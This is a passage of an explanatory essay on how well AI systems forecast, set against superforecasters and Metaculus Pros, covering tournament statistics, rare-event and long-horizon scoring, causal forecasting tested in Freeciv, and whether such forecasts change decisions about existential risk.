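Dominus then tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market, and 442 of them were significantly worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters looked clearly better (p = 0.004 and 0.017), but hundreds of tests will produce a few such results by luck. After a standard correction for the number of tests, no set of forecasts was significantly better than the market.

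Dominus argues that the two uncorrected results still provide some evidence, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already doing well on many of the same questions.

The test was also harder than it sounds because it used the market price from the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the ten-day-old price in the question. Some of the 442 may have lost only because the newer price reflected more recent information, although a system with web access could have looked it up. The result casts doubt on how much independent skill the market scores measure, but it doesn't undermine the claim of parity, because the superforecasters' lead over the market was not secure either.

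Dominus also found that scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen. This affects every entry on a given day, so it did not put Cassi ahead, but comparing an AI's August score with the humans' April score would give the wrong answer.

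### Metaculus's Pros against the bots

The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems. They started in 2024 as the AI Benchmark and are now called FutureEval. Metaculus also enters its own bots, and ten Pro forecasters answer a sample of the same questions.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 scored questions from early 2026, on subjects from elections to space. Questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The Pros answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so this test partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about superforecasters working alone. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

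Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Picking them by their results on the questions that both groups answered would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on those. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

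score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the bots assigned an event a 60% chance, the Pros assigned it 75%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative average means the Pros were more accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
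| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the teams are close, even though its score is closer to zero. An average of the two 2026 results, weighted toward the more precise one, is about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. That interval includes a small lead for either side, but not a Pro lead as large as those of 2025.

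In the April–June 2025 tournament, which had 93 shared questions, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 they gave it about 1% less. When Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros were leading by a large margin, Metaculus had not yet published the spring results.

The bots probably didn't get worse between 2024 and 2025, even though the table seems to suggest they did. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions, and Metaculus notes that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on other kinds. In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, the bots were slightly behind the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.51) but ahead on numerical ones (3.47, up from −23.2 a year earlier). The samples are small, with only 27 numerical questions in spring 2026, so it is too early to say that bots are better than the Pros on numerical questions.

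### Individual Pros and individual bots

The best individual humans have kept their lead for longer. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* found that in the first tournament the Pros' median forecast beat all 34 bots that had answered enough questions, 31 of them by a statistically significant margin. In the next tournament, the Pros finished ahead of all 32 bots. By then the top bot was about as well calibrated as the Pros, but Metaculus found that it lost because the Pros were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

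In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and the tenth finished behind two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen's Atlas. By summer, only four Pros were ahead of every bot, and four of the top ten places went to bots. Rankings like these involve a lot of luck, and in spring the bots' deficits were mostly well within the margin of error. But the order has been fairly consistent, which suggests that the best Pros are still a little better than any single bot.

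Customers who buy forecasts usually get one system, not the median of ten. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Adding more bots to a team helps only if they forecast well. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that runs several times a year. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that a simple bot using OpenAI's o1 model came 25th against 617 humans in the equivalent contest in early 2025. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

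A bot called laertes was leading the unfinished summer Cup on August 20 with 661 points. Two humans followed with 621 and 588, and bots from Cassi and Mantic were fourth and fifth. Bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

de Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AIs are the equals of human forecasters. Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, especially when hundreds of people enter and everyone looks at the winner. Bots also have an advantage in stamina. For one recent Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Few people would do that for a share of a $5,000 prize.

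## Can AI forecasts improve decisions about existential risk?

Most tournament questions are about the next few months. People trying to prevent a catastrophe need to know the probability of an event that may have no precedent and may be decades away, and how much a particular policy would reduce that probability. The near-tie between bots and Pros that Wilson reported is only weak evidence that AI forecasters can make these estimates.

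### Rare events

If the true chance of an engineered pandemic in a given year is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, a safeguard that halves the risk will look ten times as valuable as it is. But the error worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The gap between Bridgewater's system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench was about forty times as large, and even that could easily have been due to chance.

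Scoring forecasters on more questions about rare events only slowly shows who is more accurate. Suppose each event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Over 100 independent questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score. It takes about 300 such questions with no events to rule out a 1% chance at the usual 95% confidence level. Forecasters can't build such a record for human extinction, because no one would survive to score the forecasts if it happened.

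*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a 2023 essay on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. In every year without a pandemic, someone who always says 0% scores slightly better than someone who says 2%. The first pandemic would wipe out the advantage from 99 quiet years, but it takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then the person who dismisses the danger has the better record.

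A partial solution is to forecast more common events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as laboratory accidents. These happen often enough to score the forecasts, but a forecaster that predicts accidents well may still misjudge how often they lead to pandemics.

### Long horizons

There is little evidence about anyone's long-range accuracy. In Philip Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. In a later study, experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07. That result is hard to interpret because a good score is easy to get if most of the variables rarely change. Forecasters who practise on short-range questions may also learn to expect slow change, which helps over three months but may mislead them over twenty years.

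ForecastBench cannot yet settle whether AI forecasts improve decisions about existential risk. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out in early 2026 that most of its resolved questions were short-range and rich in data.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models made worse forecasts when exponential growth was followed by a fall. They gave about 30 models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of possible later values. In 50 simulated epidemics, where cases grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. When growth was linear but followed by the same kind of fall, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61.

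The same thing happened with real data on COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues had chosen these cases because the growth eventually ended, which could have exaggerated the effect. So they also tested 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, without selecting for severity, and found a weaker version of the pattern (−0.41 at 20 weeks).

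The capable models recognized the exponential growth and raised the top of their forecast ranges to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, it noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Yes/no questions can hide this mistake. Merrill and colleagues used a measure called the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

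CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *x* or less, *y* is the actual outcome, and 1[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. Suppose an outbreak causes 500 cases. One forecaster gave a 90% chance of 500 cases and a 10% chance of 10,000, while another gave a 90% chance of 500 and a 10% chance of a million. If the question was whether cases would exceed 1,000, both said 10% and get the same Brier score. But their CRPS values are 95 and 9,995, and that difference would matter to a health ministry deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

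The tests used models without search or other scaffolding, and most gave them little time to reason. A scaffold that looks up what happened in earlier epidemics might well do better. When the prompt named the country and the start date, the more capable models became the better forecasters of COVID-19. Similar information made no difference on hyperinflation, though, and in a strategy game, the tendency for more capable models to do worse was stronger among models that could reason at length. The result matters for existential risk because pandemics, and perhaps AI progress, involve the kind of explosive growth that these models struggled to forecast.

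### What would a policy change?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens. A causal forecast gives the probability of that outcome if someone makes the event happen. People deciding on a policy need the causal forecast, because a conditional forecast can make a harmful policy look helpful or a helpful one look harmful.

Suppose a government is considering a law that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The law is more likely to pass after a biological scare. These numbers are invented:

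| Situation | Chance of situation | Chance the law passes | Outbreak risk without the law | Outbreak risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scare | 20% | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The law reduces the risk by 40% in both situations. But the probability of an outbreak given that the law passes is 4.2%, compared with 1.5% given that it does not, because the law mostly passes when the danger is already high. Someone who read only these conditional forecasts might conclude that screening causes outbreaks. If the government always passed the law, the risk would be 1.7%, compared with 2.8% if it never did.

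Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI could estimate the law's effect on the risk by adding more conditions to its forecasts. In the example, it would forecast the scare and the calm separately, which would make the law's benefit obvious. Ten yes/no conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. The method only works if the conditions include everything important that affects both the law and the risk. Outcomes cannot confirm the answer, because the government either passes the law or doesn't, and only one of the two results can be observed.

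Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters in about late 2025, they also did significantly worse on ordinary conditional questions than on standard ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. The researchers expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected to have a better answer from a new benchmark within months.

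### Replaying history in Freeciv

Researchers can't rerun history under a different policy, so the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technology and go to war. The researchers can save a game, change one thing and let it continue.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) reports results from this method. A model receives a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For the causal test, the researchers either switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. They then compared two sets of the model's forecasts, made with and without knowledge of the change, with what happened in the altered game.

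All nine models tested were more accurate on average when they had information about the change. The average gains were small, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Some of this improvement must have been easy, since a civilization that has just received 500 gold will probably be richer for a while. A forecast can also improve by moving in the right direction, even if it doesn't move nearly far enough.

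In a further check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless condition to the question hardly changed the Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without one). Adding the real condition, a switch to a republic, worsened the score to 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the condition's content, not just to the word "if". That seems right, but the model may also have badly misjudged the effects of becoming a republic.

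Lee and colleagues call the causal tests a demonstration. The tests also don't yet have a human standard for comparison. Ten people tried 24 of the ordinary questions, and their combined forecasts were slightly worse than giving every option equal probability.

Alexander hopes that Freeciv can at least show how much less accurate AIs are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones, even if every kind of question is harder in the real world. This is a reasonable place to start, but Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while companies and governments look for ways around a new law. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark that uses the game, warns in its ethics statement that good performance does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

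### Forecasting AI progress

For people who see AI as the main source of existential risk, the most useful forecasts would be about AI itself, but these are also among the forecasts that have gone most obviously wrong. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

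In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on a forecasting panel, included his own wrong forecasts.

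| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
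| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These errors all go in the same direction, which suggests a systematic fault. Todd identifies two causes of his own errors. He was unsure whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread benchmark scores, because early progress on a steady exponential trend looks deceptively small. On such a trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

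The opposite view is that forecasters were mostly unlucky about one thing, the pace of AI progress since 2024. All the forecasts in the table depend on it, so someone who misjudged it would miss on all of them, and four misses are not four independent pieces of evidence. Events given a 5% chance should also happen about one time in twenty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%). It was too low on a test of computer use (60%, against 72.6%) and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on employment or GDP by now.

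On balance, forecasts do seem to be too low, at least about what AI systems can do. Epoch AI's larger misses were also on the low side, and forecasters gave the Millennium Problem a 5% chance when the faster trend had been visible for well over a year. But raising every forecast to correct for this would be risky, because the models that Merrill and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, following exponential growth past the point where it ended.

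Knowing how fast AI will improve may also become less useful than knowing how people will respond. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people who forecast AI's technical progress very well by extending trends on a graph did worse on politics and geopolitics, which increasingly shape what happens. One of Alexander's reasons for dismissing the AI forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China was that AI experts, including safety advocates, had beaten superforecasters on the future course of AI (Astral Codex Ten). But whether the two rivals will sign a treaty is mainly a political question, so that record may not carry over.

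### From a forecast to a decision

Experimental evidence suggests that AI can improve people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language-model assistant. People with a GPT-4 assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group with an older model that did not help with forecasting. Even an assistant that the researchers had instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped. The models are now long out of date, and the experiment measured forecasts, not decisions.

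The forecast about colds that Alexander bought from FutureSearch is closer to what a funder would use. Besides giving the 7% estimate, the system offered to compare nasal sprays, vaccines and air cleaning, which could be more useful to a donor. It put the project's budget at under $500 million, and even a 7% chance of halving the country's colds might be worth that. The project's value depends on how much it raises that chance. If colds already had a 5% chance of halving without it, the project would add only two percentage points.

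The system also described its target as very hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration", so even the answer to a question about nasal sprays depends partly on a forecast of AI progress. Alexander was also trying out a product rather than deciding on a grant.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lets readers compare AI forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those from Metaculus and, for six events, with a survey of experts. It also includes each system's reasoning, so readers can see where an AI disagreed with the experts and why. Mantic made its forecasts on June 16 and the Metaculus figures date from August 11, so the comparison is not a clean test of accuracy, but anyone can check later which forecasts were right.

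Examples of AI forecasts changing decisions are harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute advises government agencies and AI companies, but most of the details are confidential. In one public case, the institute says, human forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks soon, which helped prompt the funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better ones. No published study seems to have measured whether access to an AI forecaster changes what officials or funders decide.

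### Will anyone listen?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander is fairly pessimistic about forecasts changing government policy. He argues that governments already adopt policies that hardly any honest expert supports, so adding an AI forecaster to the experts may not make much difference. People with a capable chatbot on their phones also keep repeating claims that it could quickly correct.

He does see some advantages of AI systems over human forecasters. An 11% estimate can sound falsely precise coming from a person, but people expect that precision from a machine. A single well-known system can also build a reputation that all its users can cite, whereas a hired team of superforecasters has to explain itself to each new audience. He thinks many years of accurate forecasts might make people more willing to listen.

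Forecasters may be responsible for some of this neglect. According to the essay on Sempere's website, forecasts about AI have rarely been tied to a decision. In one Metaculus tournament, forecasters predicted how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030, and it is hard to think of anyone who would act differently because of the answer. Cheap forecasts on demand address this complaint well, because a grantmaker can now ask about the exact grant under consideration. They do less to address the complaint about governments, which often have the relevant advice and ignore it.

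A probability alone is also hard to use because it doesn't show what to change. The same essay says that forecasters have often been more useful when they studied a topic in depth and wrote a report containing predictions. AI forecasters can also explain their predictions, and a reader can sometimes catch a mistake in the explanation. For example, anyone who read Opus 4.6's reasoning about Brazil would have seen that the model mentioned currency reform and then dropped the idea.

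*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) points out that someone who buys a finished forecast, even an excellent one, can miss the benefits of helping to make it. A good planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and research by Tetlock and others found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. An official who reads a five-minute report gets little of this. But few officials have time for such an exercise on every question, so without AI forecasts, they would probably make most decisions with no forecast.

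### Forecasts that change what they predict

Harford also worries about very powerful companies controlling the forecasting systems. He cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. A company or government could bias a forecast to make its own plans look inevitable. Alexander's remedy is to have many AIs bet against each other in prediction markets, so that biased ones lose money. This could work for elections but not for extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings. Markets also have trouble with causal questions, since they can only pay out on observable outcomes.

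Even an honest forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If an AI gives a 20% chance of a dangerous laboratory leak, and the laboratory responds by fixing its ventilation, there will probably be no leak. The forecast then looks like a false alarm, although it may have prevented a disaster. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by asking the AI how likely a leak is if nobody acts, but once somebody acts, nobody can check that forecast against what happened.

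A pessimistic forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If funders read that a treaty to slow down AI has a 1% chance of success and stop paying for work on it, the treaty becomes less likely. Its failure would then seem to confirm the forecast, even if the original chance was much higher.
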